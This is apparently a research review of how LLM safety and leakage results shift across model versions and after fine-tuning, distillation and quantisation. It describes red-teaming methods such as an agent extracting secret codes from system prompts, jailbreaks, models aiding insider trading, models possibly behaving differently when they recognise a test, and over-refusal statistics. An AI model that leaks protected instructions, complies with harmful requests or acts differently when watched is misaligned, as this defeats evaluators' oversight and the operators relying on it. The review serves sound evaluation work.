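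A setting can also matter more than the version. Gemini 3 attempted persuasion on about 90 percent of the extreme claims with low reasoning effort and about 25 percent with high effort. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 35 percent, so the new generation is either much worse or somewhat better, depending on an option that a tester may have left at its default. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero regardless of the setting.

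Model size predicts these results poorly. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model, attempted persuasion on nearly all extreme claims, but Gemini 3 Flash attempted it much less often than the larger Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o-mini did worse than GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two of the smaller models in the 2025 tests, were among the most cautious, and much more cautious than Claude Opus 4.

The Brazilian company Maritaca AI tested size more directly, within one generation of Qwen. It had other models try to persuade a Qwen model to write essays it often refused to write, on six topics with a scientific consensus. The version of Qwen 3.5 with 397 billion parameters complied 10 to 40 percent of the time, depending on the persuading model, and the version with 4 billion complied 13 to 48 percent of the time. The older Qwen 2.5 7B never refused, so in this test a change of generation mattered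 much more than a hundredfold difference in size.

### Are model families more stable than this?

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, report that behaviour varies less within a model family than between families, and that one snapshot is reasonably representative of its family, at least for the generations they tested. They ran 21 open-weight models at temperature zero on four public test sets, and measured over-refusal and harmful compliance, the share of toxic prompts that get an unsafe answer. If their findings were generally true, testers would have much less reason to repeat their probes after an update.

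The evidence comes mainly from ToxiGen, a set of hateful and neutral statements about social groups. On ToxiGen, the Llama models from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to between 0.03 and 0.11 percent of toxic prompts. Rates so close to zero leave little room for differences between models. Changing the judge model made a bigger difference than changing the Llama generation. Llama 3.1 8B's rate was 0.11 percent with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and 1.12 percent with Qwen 2.5 32B.

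Over-refusal has more room to vary, and in the Llama family it did. Al Hasan and Biswas mention an increase on ToxiGen from 6.6 percent for Llama 2 to 8.6 for Llama 3.1, but their full results show 17.1 percent for Llama 3 in between. On OR-Bench, whose harmless requests superficially resemble harmful ones, the family's over-refusal ranged from 0.3 to 11.1 percent (all figures in the table are percentages):

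| Model | Over-refusal, ToxiGen | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Harmful compliance, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.6 | 10.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.1 | 11.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.0 | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 3.2 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 2.7 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

A tester who treated Llama 3 8B as representative of its family would have badly misjudged Llama 3.3 70B, which almost never refused harmless requests but gave unsafe answers to 4.4 percent of toxic ones. Qwen is more consistent, though its harmful compliance fell from 4.3 to 0.3 percent in one generation. The paper's statistical tests don't establish the claim either (*p* = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance).

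Knowing who made a model does help predict its average attack success over a broad set of prompts. In the results of Ford and colleagues, the four families rank in the same order in both generations, with Pixtral the most vulnerable, followed by Qwen, GPT and Claude. No family's overall attack success moved by more than about 10 points between generations, while Pixtral 12B and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were 53 points apart.

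An average is much less useful for predicting the result of a particular probe, because it can barely change while many individual answers do. On a medical licensing exam, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points between March and June 2023, although 27.9 percent of its answers changed. A low rate of unsafe answers on one set of prompts also may not carry over to another. Qwen 2.5 7B gave unsafe answers to 0.2 percent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, but the same model never refused in Maritaca AI's test.

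Al Hasan and Biswas tested no GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and Kowal and colleagues saw the largest swings in Gemini. A conclusion drawn from a few generations of downloadable models may not apply to commercial models, because their developers can release new versions every few weeks in response to complaints, as Google may have done in 2025.

### Published probes age

All of these comparisons are valid only if a fixed probe measures the same thing on every version. A published probe may not, because its wording can end up in the training data of later models. If a model learns to refuse that wording but still answers close variants, the measured failure rate falls but users are hardly any safer. GPT-4's better resistance to the jailbreak in June 2023 may partly result from this kind of training. Chen and colleagues used the most popular entry in a large public collection of jailbreaks,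 so OpenAI had good reason to train against it.

Publishing a probe can apparently also raise models' failure rate on it. In a scenario published in 2024, a model acting as a stock trader is under pressure to use an insider tip. Researchers later wrote 200 variants with the same meaning, 50 in each of four length classes, and ran each variant and the original 100 times per model. Llama 3 helped with the illegal trade in more than 85 percent of runs with the original wording, but in 1 percent of runs with shorter versions. Qwen 3 never helped when the text was much shorter than the original, and helped about 30 percent of the time when it was slightly shorter. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time.

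Llama 3 and Qwen 3 could evidently recognize that insider trading was wrong, since they refused it when the scenario was worded differently. One possible explanation is that the published text came with an account of a model making the trade, and models trained on that text may continue the familiar story. This remains a guess because outsiders cannot check the training data and the length of the text also matters. Llama 2 failed more often on longer versions, with no distinct peak at the original. Older models, including Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen 2, also failed most often near the original's wording and length, though the pattern was weaker. Whatever the cause, Llama 3 would have seemed almost always unsafe to a tester who ran only the published scenario and almost always safe to one who ran only the short versions.

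The same doubt applies to the persuasion results. Kowal and colleagues shared an early version of their work with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and later published their code. The near-zero rates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 may reflect a general improvement or training on very similar requests. Testing the models on a fresh set of claims, in a different format and kept private, would help distinguish between these explanations.

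### Probes that look like tests

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The written reasoning of some recent models contains statements that a scenario looks like an evaluation. If a new version detects tests more often than the old one did, and is more careful when it does, its failure rate would fall in the test and stay the same in ordinary use. The failure rate in the test could also rise, if a model treats a harmful request as an exercise in which complying does no harm.

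The persuasion test is easy to recognise because its instructions begin with a statement that this is a research study. Kowal and colleagues removed that sentence and another that urges the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Gemini 3 Pro's attempt rate on extreme claims then fell from almost 100 percent to 75 percent. The mention of research may have made the model more likely to comply, but the urging could just as well have done so, since both sentences were removed together.

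Gemini's lower rate at high reasoning effort is similarly ambiguous, because longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to detect both the harm and the test. A tester can't tell from the answers alone which it detected. To find out, the tester would need pairs of probes that make the same request and differ only in how artificial they look.

### Several changes at once

Even if a probe still measures the same thing after an update, the comparison is between whole releases. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in its training data, post-training and use of reasoning, and OpenAI may also have changed the filters around it. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that tests through an API can't attribute a difference in results to any one of these. Two of their four pairs are also not simply successive versions. Pixtral Large is much bigger than Pixtral 12B, and Qwen Omni belongs to a different product line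 from Qwen VL Plus.

Researchers' explanations for their results are therefore mostly conjecture. Chen and colleagues thought it likely that OpenAI had added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4 in June 2023, but retraining the model could have produced the same refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the resemblance within model families to post-training rather than architecture, but the models they tested differ in both, as well as in training data, and they did not vary any of these separately.

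Later researchers often cannot fill gaps in the testing because providers withdraw old versions. By the time Kowal and colleagues tested the June release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google had begun to retire the previews, so their comparison had to rely on answers they had collected months before.

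## Leakage probes across one provider's models

A model that refuses more harmful requests than its predecessor does not necessarily protect secrets better. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks less well than its own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, although it attributed most of the gap in one test to scoring errors. The Claude models did as well or slightly better at resisting attempts to extract a secret.

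The effect of model size also seems to depend on whether the model discloses a secret when asked or reveals traces of it in unrelated answers.

### Secrets disclosed on request

OpenAI hid a password or phrase in the system prompt and sent each model prompts designed to extract it. On the easier of two such tests, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 scored perfectly. On the harder one, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI also replayed conversations in which a user tries to talk the model out of following its system instructions. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did slightly better than o3 and clearly better than the other OpenAI models. This comparison favours Claude, because OpenAI's testers had found those conversations by attacking OpenAI models. Anthropic says both companies tested through APIs, with some external filters relaxed, so many of its findings will not apply to ChatGPT.

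A perfect score on fixed prompts is weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who adapts. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) set an AI agent against 363 models from a single catalogue. Each model's system prompt contained a random 16-character code and an instruction never to reveal it. The agent, which a researcher steered for part of the campaign, tried one technique after another to make the model output the exact code. Many of the successful requests asked the model to rework its instructions, often in another language. The agent obtained the code from 296 models, including Sonnet 4 and o3, which had both scored perfectly in OpenAI's easier test.

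The results for some of the main product lines were as follows:

| Line | Gave up the code | Kept it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, standard | 4o, 4.1, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 5, 5.5, 5.6 Sol, 6 Astra, 6 Sol |
| GPT, smaller | 5 nano, 5.4 mini, 5.4 nano | 5 mini, 5.6 Terra, 5.6 Luna, 6 Luna |
| Claude Opus | 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 5, 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 4, 4.5, 4.6, 5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Gemini Flash | 2.5, 3, 3.5 | 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 |
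| Grok | 4.20, 4.3, 4.5 | 4.6, 4.7 |

The newest models in each of these lines kept the code secret, but OpenAI's line did not improve steadily. GPT-5 kept it secret, the next three standard models in the table revealed it, and GPT-5.5 kept it secret again. Where models of the same generation differed, the smaller one tended to fail. GPT-5 nano, Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite revealed the code, while GPT-5, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

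Serpa and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such comparisons. Each model has only one outcome, with no repeat runs, and "kept it" means only that the agent's attempts failed. A model also left the queue as soon as it revealed the code, so the table does not distinguish a model that revealed it on the first request from one that did so after dozens.

The order in which the agent tried its techniques roughly indicates how long each model resisted. The agent worked alone for about five and a half hours, starting with ready-made techniques in English and French and trying other languages later. Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6 leaked in response to English techniques, most of them from the first round. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 leaked only when a request involved another language, and Opus 5 did not leak at all. The Opus line therefore seems to have improved gradually. In OpenAI's line, GPT-5.1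 and 5.2 leaked in English, and GPT-5.4 leaked only in another language.

GPT-5.1 could have done worse than GPT-5 because of its new weights or because of its default reasoning setting. Serpa and colleagues mention no reasoning setting in their requests, so the models probably ran at their defaults. Of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, only GPT-5.1 does not reason by default, and only GPT-5.1 revealed the code. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, which reason for longer, did not reveal it. Reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, since o3 and GPT-5 nano also reason by default and revealed the code. The campaign also capped each answer at 2,048 tokens. If a Pro model used all of those tokens on reasoning, it could have kept the code secret only because it never reached an answer. Running GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 at the same reasoning effort, with a higher cap, would show how much of the difference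 comes from the weights.

Anthropic's classifiers cover Sonnet 5.5 but not Sonnet 5, which may have contributed to the change between the two models. Several of the agent's techniques tried to make a model print its internal reasoning. The classifiers can block such requests, and a blocked request would look as if the model had kept the secret.

### Ranking system instructions above user requests

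A model receives the system prompt, the user's messages and any retrieved documents as one stream of text, with labels that mark where each part came from. Its architecture does not force it to follow one label over another, so developers train it to follow an order of priority, usually called the instruction hierarchy. Serpa and colleagues explain that Wallace and colleagues formalised this training in 2024. The training uses examples in which a user's request conflicts with the system prompt, and the model learns to follow the system prompt. Because the model learns this behaviour from examples, it can fail when an attack looks unlike them.

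Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not teach it to keep a random code secret. The code is harmless in itself, so a check for dangerous content gives no reason to withhold it. This is probably one reason why leakage and refusal can change independently between versions.

OpenAI compared GPT-5 mini with a version that had extra hierarchy training. The score on conflicts between system and user rose from 0.84 to 0.95, while the score on conflicts between system and developer stayed at 0.86. The over-refusal score improved from 0.79 to 1.00 on one test set and fell from 0.91 to 0.90 on another. OpenAI reports no loss of capability, but the new version's win rate against o1 in comparisons of chat answers fell from 71 to 66 percent. The conflict tests cover many kinds of instructions, so they do not measure how much less the new version would leak.

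The hierarchy offers little protection when the secret comes from the user. *PrivDrift* (Maldonado Romero, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 1,000 conversations in which a user mentions personal information and a later message asks for it, usually after a change of topic. GPT-OSS-120B disclosed the information in 78 percent of requests for email addresses and 71 percent of those for phone numbers, but in 0.14 percent of those for US Social Security numbers and none for credit card numbers. The model apparently reacts to how sensitive the information looks, much as it does when it refuses harmful requests.

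Some of these disclosures may not be failures. A user who asks an assistant for the phone number they gave it a few minutes ago normally wants the number. A newer version with a lower leak rate on this test might just be less useful, unless the conversation makes clear that a different person is asking.

### Traces in harmless answers

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano both revealed the code when the agent pressed them for it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* reports a large difference between the two models when nobody asks for the secret. Its decoders, small models trained on answers written with known secrets, predicted secret numbers from harmless output such as lists of random numbers. From GPT-5.4's output, they recovered 99.5 percent of the digits of two-digit secrets and 63 percent of the digits of four-digit secrets, compared with 10 percent expected from guessing. GPT-5.4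 nano leaked shorter secrets, with the decoders identifying 37 percent of single digits, but their results were at chance for secrets of four or more digits.

Size alone does not explain the difference, because one of Google's small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, leaked heavily. When the secret had eight digits, the decoders identified the first digit 93 percent of the time from Flash-Lite and every time from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper proposes that more capable models leak more, but it presents the evidence as only suggestive. Models that scored higher in a public ranking tended to write less varied digits, but the correlation is no longer statistically significant if either of two particular models is removed from the set of eight.

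The paper has better evidence for another explanation, that models avoid writing the number they are protecting. A model with the secret 47 rarely includes 47 in a list of random numbers, and a decoder can learn to detect the omission. Models that avoided the secret more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight models, although this mostly reflects the difference between leaky and resistant models. When the prompt contained several numbers, the decoders could recover only the protected one.

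If this explanation is right, the wording of the system prompt also matters. The decoders recovered 64 percent of the digits from Claude Opus 4.6 when the prompt contained a long confidentiality policy, and 5 percent when it contained a one-line instruction. An app builder who replaces a short instruction with a stern policy while upgrading the model could easily blame the new model for the leak. But Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked strongly under every wording.

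Post-training seems to increase this kind of leakage. The paper compared successive training stages of OLMo-3-32B-Think, an open-weight model. The decoder's remaining uncertainty about a two-digit secret was 2.91 bits after pretraining and 1.37 bits after the last stage of post-training, so the finished model revealed more.

*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) tested whether a model's stories reveal a secret word. The model was given the word, told not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained the word itself, but a model whose secret was "violin" described a slender stringed instrument. A second model then read two stories and had to pick the one written with a particular secret, so guessing would be right half the time.

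| Writer | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | No detectable leak |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59% |
| Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 83–84% |

The Llama models come from three releases, so their size and version change together. The Gemma models all come from one release, which makes them a better test of the effect of size, though nearly all of their increase happens between 4 and 12 billion parameters.

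Holtzman and West suggest that larger models attend better to the system prompt throughout a long text. They also suggest that larger models write more varied texts, so that a faint influence can decide between two ideas the model is equally likely to choose. Short jokes provide some support for the second suggestion. They revealed nothing about the secret, because the models kept telling the same few jokes. Opus 4.6 told the same joke for 11 of its 15 secret words.

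A third possibility is that the small models were bad at guessing the secrets. By default, the same model wrote the stories and guessed the secrets. If that was also true of the small models, their failure to find a secret might reflect poor guessing rather than a story that leaked less. The result can depend on which model guesses. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, identified the secrets in Llama 4's stories 64 percent of the time, whereas Llama 4 itself identified them 79 percent of the time. Using one strong model to guess the secrets in all the stories would address this problem.

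A researcher could test the attention account by moving the secret from the system prompt to the user's message, next to the request for a story. This change raised the rate of correct choices for all five main models in the study. It should also raise the rates for small models if they leak less because they lose track of the system prompt. Another check would be to remove the secrecy instruction. If a small model's stories still showed no trace of the word, the model would probably be ignoring the word. The most direct test would be to stop an open-weight model from attending to the secret word while it writes and see whether the trace disappears.

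The small number of stories also limits these results. Most of the percentages for the main models are based on 420 choices, but these involve only 15 stories per model, which the guesser saw in every possible pair. The study's significance tests treat the choices as independent and so overstate the evidence. Holtzman and West note that Opus 4.6 leaked more than Sonnet 4.6 (78 against 70 percent), as one would expect if Opus is larger. With a different set of words, the gap was smaller (63 against 60 percent).

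### Text from the training data

Larger models generally memorise more of their training text than smaller ones trained on the same data. Comparing successive commercial versions is much harder, because the training data usually changes as well. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a passage that appears only in the newer version's output was added to the data after the last release or was already there in fewer copies.

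A model may have memorised a passage even if a tester fails to extract it. For example, a model might be prompted with the text that precedes a 50-token passage and give each correct next token a probability of 90 percent. At temperature 1, it will reproduce the whole passage with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent, so there is a 21 percent chance that the passage never appears in 300 attempts. At temperature zero, the same model would reproduce it on the first attempt, because the correct token is always the most likely one.

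If a new version gives each correct token a probability of 95 percent instead of 90, the chance of producing the full 50-token passage rises to 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7 percent, about fifteen times as high. A tester who samples a few dozen answers would probably find the passage in the new version but not in the old one, and might report a new leak even though both versions had memorised it.

Refusals and output filters can also hide memorised text, and a different opening might produce it. The tester can calculate the probability of the passage directly if the model has open weights. A negative result from a commercial model shows only that these prompts, at these settings, did not produce the passage in this number of runs.

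### How the scoring can reverse a ranking

Exact matching works well for random codes. There are about 5 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 16 letters and digits, so a model has almost no chance of guessing the right one. But exact matching misses a leak if the model prints only 15 of the 16 characters or prints the whole code in an encoded form. Serpa and colleagues left one partial leak out of their count for this reason. Exact matching also correctly counts accidental leaks as failures. In one of OpenAI's examples, Opus 4 recognised an attack and concluded that it should return nothing, but printed the password while explaining why.

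System prompts are longer, and testers often score how much of the text a model reproduces. The threshold for counting a leak can then decide which version looks better. Suppose that in 100 runs an old version prints the whole prompt 5 times and only the first half another 40 times, while the new version prints the whole prompt 10 times and none of it in the other 90 runs. The new version leaks twice as often if only a complete copy counts, but the old version leaks more than four times as often if half the prompt is enough.

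Overlap also needs a baseline, because system prompts are similar enough that a model inventing generic instructions will share many phrases with the real ones. Testers can compare the output with both the real prompt and an unrelated prompt for a similar product. An invented prompt should match both about equally, while a leaked one should match the real prompt much better. Testers who write the system prompt themselves can also plant a random marker string in it. If the marker appears in the output, the model must have copied at least that part.

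Some studies count a conversation as a leak if any of several requests succeeds. In Maldonado Romero's results, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-VL-235B leaked equally often per request, at about 37.5 percent. But each conversation was tested with three versions of the request, and at least one succeeded in 47.7 percent of conversations with GPT-OSS and 54.6 percent with Qwen. Which model leaks more can also depend on the type of secret. GPT-OSS disclosed phone numbers more often than Qwen (71 against 57 percent) but email addresses slightly less often (78 against 81 percent).

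Traces in harmless text are measured by how much better than chance a guesser does, and the ranking of models depends on the guesser's task. When the guesser had to name the secret word, Holtzman and West found Opus 4.6 much leakier than Llama 4, with 14 correct answers in 30 trials compared with 8. Llama 4 was slightly leakier when the guesser only had to choose between two stories, with 79 percent correct compared with 78 percent for Opus.

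A model can also leak its secret while scoring low. In another test, Holtzman and West told the models to avoid every theme connected with the secret. A model that leaked nothing would score 50 percent, but the guesser picked the right story for GPT-5.4 only 9 percent of the time, the lowest figure among the seven models. GPT-5.4 had steered so far from its secret that the guesser almost always chose the other story. Anyone who knew this could reverse the guesser's choice and be right 91 percent of the time.

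## Experiments that change one thing in an open-weight model

Comparisons of released versions cannot separate the effects of a provider's changes, but researchers who have a model's weights can isolate one change by copying the model, altering only that one thing, and running the same probes on both versions under the same settings. If the results differ by more than the noise, the alteration caused the difference. Most of this research concerns three routine steps in preparing a model for use: further training on harmless data, distillation into a smaller model, and quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits.

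### Further training on harmless data

Companies often fine-tune a general model for a narrower job, such as customer support. Research from 2023 and 2024 showed that this can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews this work, including a finding that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to weaken refusal most. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B became substantially less safe after training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, though the decline was smaller than after training on harmful examples.

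Fine-tuning on maths problems can affect whether a model refuses harmful requests, because the training objective covers only the examples in the data. Fine-tuning minimises −E[log π(*y*|*x*)], where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives to the answer *y* after the prompt *x*. If the data contain no harmful requests and no refusals, this objective doesn't penalise the model for refusing less often.

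After fine-tuning, the model apparently still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. *DataShield* (2026) compares models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning on harmless data, and finds that harmful and harmless prompts remain clearly separable while the models become more likely to comply. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that fine-tuning disrupts an output-side mechanism that routes harmful requests to a refusal. On this account, refusal is easy to lose and restore, and ordinary benchmark scores hold up because the model retains the knowledge they measure.

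Training on harmless data can also make a model leak private details. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) generated 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally useful answers. In one, the assistant asks permission before using the user's emails or files. In the other, it uses whatever seems relevant. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on each kind of answer, then tested both copies on 493 scenarios in which an assistant has to judge whether to share a user's private details.

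The copies that had learned to ask first lost less than 1.5 percent of their original accuracy. The others lost 70 percent on average, and GPT-4o mini lost 98 percent. Llama 3 8B is the only one of the six models with open weights. The researchers trained the other five, all OpenAI models, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but the comparison still isolates the effect of the training data because both copies of each model went through the same process.

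Carelessness with personal information is not very surprising in a model trained to use it without asking, so Goel and colleagues' results with ordinary datasets are better evidence of a side effect. Training on conversations about emotional situations lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o mini by 24 percent and that of GPT-4.1 mini by 20 percent. Customer-support conversations lowered it by 17 and 19 percent, and even programming examples that print internal variables lowered it by 20 and 19 percent.

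After the emotional and customer-support training, scores on AgentHarm, a test of malicious tasks for agents, changed by at most 2 percent, and scores on commonsense questions held steady or improved. A developer who re-ran only those two tests would have found nothing wrong. Training on GSM8K left the privacy score almost unchanged, although the same maths problems weakened refusal in the *RefusalGuard* experiments. The models and training methods differed, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they are another reason not to use a safety probe in place of a leakage probe.

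Goel and colleagues also tested whether the loss of privacy depended on changing the weights. They put up to 256 examples of the overeager assistant into the prompt instead of training on them, and found no significant loss of privacy. In Llama 3 8B, they measured the direction in the model's internal activity that separates discreet answers from leaky ones. Fine-tuning nearly reversed this direction in the final layer, while the corresponding direction for commonsense questions hardly changed.

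### Distillation into a smaller model

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three students on a standard set of harmless instructions. The students had already had safety training, so the experiment measured how much of it they would lose. The training minimised

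*L* = (1 − α)*L*_CE + α*L*_KD, with α = 0.5.

The first term rewards the student for predicting the reference answer, and the second penalises it when its next-token probabilities differ from the teacher's.

They distilled each student once with its chat template, the special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins, and once on plain text. They then tested every student in the chat format. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two public test sets, and a usefulness score based on overlap with reference answers:

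| Student | Training | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 26.7 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| | Plain text | 27.4 | 29.8 | 24.8 |
| | Chat template | 30.9 | 39.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 16.0 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| | Plain text | 19.2 | 14.3 | 23.6 |
| | Chat template | 51.4 | 19.6 | 30.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | None | 36.3 | 17.7 | 22.5 |
| | Plain text | 34.9 | 17.8 | 24.0 |
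| | Chat template | 41.0 | 30.8 | 29.0 |

The students that lost the most safety also gained the most usefulness, so a developer who looked only at the last column would have chosen the least safe version of each model. Training on plain text reduced safety less, perhaps because it changes less of the model's behavior in the chat format.

Some of this damage would have happened without a teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data with the chat template raised Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench to 53.2 percent and Qwen's on HarmBench to 31.9 percent, slightly more than distillation did. On HarmBench, however, distillation raised the rate more than fine-tuning did for both Llama (39.8 versus 22.5 percent) and Gemma (19.6 versus 13.3 percent).

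In Budathoki and colleagues' experiments, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 18.3 percent when only the student used the chat template, 16.9 percent when only the teacher used it, and 51.4 percent when both did. They conclude that the student's template is the main cause, but these figures suggest that the combination matters more.

A student can also learn from the teacher's written answers, without seeing its probabilities. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make students safer with this method, which instead made them less safe. The paper suggests that the students magnified a small weakness in the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, against which jailbreaks succeeded 3.1 percent of the time. It acknowledges that the general effect of harmless fine-tuning could also explain the result.

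Distillation has the opposite effect on training-data leakage. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, trained a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million passages of web text. They used the same passages to distil the teacher into a 1.4-billion-parameter model and to fine-tune another model of that size without a teacher. To test memorisation, they gave each model 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 50.

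The teacher reproduced 0.33 percent of the passages, the fine-tuned small model 0.17 percent, and the student trained on the teacher's probabilities 0.07 percent. The student also predicted new text slightly better than the fine-tuned model, so it hadn't simply learned less. Of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the fine-tuned model had not, the student reproduced only 18. Training on probabilities shows the student several plausible next tokens at each step, so it pushes the student less strongly towards the exact wording. Students trained on the teacher's written text instead reproduced 2.7 times as many of the passages that only the teacher had memorised.

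A distilled model may therefore fail more safety probes than a model trained without a teacher and still recite less of its training data.

### Quantisation

Developers usually train models with 16 bits per weight. Rounding each weight to 8 or 4 bits, called quantisation, saves memory, so people who run open models on their own computers often use 4-bit copies, and some hosting companies serve quantised versions. With 4 bits, each weight can take only sixteen values within its group.

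Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small models with their 8-bit and 4-bit copies, using the 8-bit copies as a check on noise. In one test, the 8-bit copies' answers received different labels from the original models' answers on 3 to 10 percent of prompts, but the changes cancelled out and the overall failure rate did not shift significantly.

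Two of the 4-bit copies changed, in opposite directions. In the first test, Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant answer, which the model had to continue. The judge model found harmful content in 18.0 percent of Qwen 2.5 3B's answers before quantisation and 24.2 percent after. Kaya's own labels gave a larger increase of 19 percentage points, but with a wide margin of error (6 to 33). In the second test, the models answered 400 jailbreak prompts without a supplied opening. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0 percent at full precision and 34.8 percent at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak more often, so it had become more cautious in general rather than better at recognising harm. The third model, Qwen3 4B, did not change significantly in either test.

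Kaya then tested whether any change of this size to the weights would have had the same effect. The 4-bit copy has weights *W* + *E*, where *W* is the original weights and *E* is the rounding error. Kaya made further copies with weights *W* + *aE* for different values of *a*, and others in which the errors were shuffled among neighbouring weights or replaced by random noise of the same size. Some of the shuffled and random copies raised refusal and others lowered it, with an average change close to zero. Doubling the real error increased both shifts, and reversing its sign gave estimates in the opposite direction, though these were not significant by themselves. The effect therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding errors. This may be why earlier studies of quantisation disagree, since every rounding method produces a different pattern. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format from a different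 program, did not significantly change either model's failure rate.

Standard quality checks did not predict these shifts. With half the rounding error, Llama's rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points, while the probability it gave to each token of a reference text fell by only about 0.5 percent on average. Earlier research cited by Kaya found that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of an answer and on a single direction in the model's internal activity. A small change there can turn a whole answer from refusal to compliance, or the reverse, but will barely affect an average over thousands of ordinary tokens. This explanation is incomplete, because some of Kaya's copies moved along the refusal direction without any change in behaviour.

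Benchmark scores sometimes fall after quantisation. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tested another set of quantised copies of Qwen3 4B on 300 items per benchmark. At 4 bits with the simpler of two methods, compliance with deceptive requests rose from 42.7 to 53.7 percent and compliance with harmful requests from 14.7 to 19.0 percent. The score for following explicit instructions hardly changed (83.3 to 82.3 percent). But the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 71.6 to 67.3 percent, and the success rate on real users' requests fell from 66.0 to 57.7 percent. With samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one for harmful requests about 16 percent of the time, and a gap as large as the one for deceptive requests much less often.

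A smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, stopped working properly at 4 bits. Its compliance with harmful requests rose from 56.7 to 77.6 percent, but 42 percent of its answers were repetitive and incoherent, and its score on a programming test fell from 41.5 to 9.2 percent. A tester who sees a similar jump in compliance should read some of the answers before calling the model unsafe.

Quantisation usually makes a model recite less of its training data. Sasi (2026), in *Bits and Memories*, tested the Pythia models, whose training text is public, on passages they were known to have memorised. Given 32 tokens, the one-billion-parameter model produced the next 32 exactly for 83.0 percent of the passages at 16 bits, 82.6 percent at 8 bits and 59.6 percent at 4 bits. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 7.58 to 7.90.

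Sasi concludes that models lose memorised text faster than general ability. The scoring explains at least part of this, because small losses per token multiply over a passage. If a model reproduces each token correctly 99 percent of the time, it reproduces a 32-token passage correctly 72 percent of the time (0.99³²). The same share of passages survived in the largest model, compared with 27 percent in the middle one and 39 percent in the smallest. Sasi's claim that the share grows with model size therefore depends mainly on the largest model.

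The effect reverses in models after unlearning, a procedure meant to remove particular text or knowledge. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) first reported that such models kept on average 21 percent of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent after 4-bit quantisation. Unlearning often changes each weight only slightly, and the rounding in quantisation can undo the change. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, an original weight of 0.52 and an unlearned weight of 0.54 both become 0.5.

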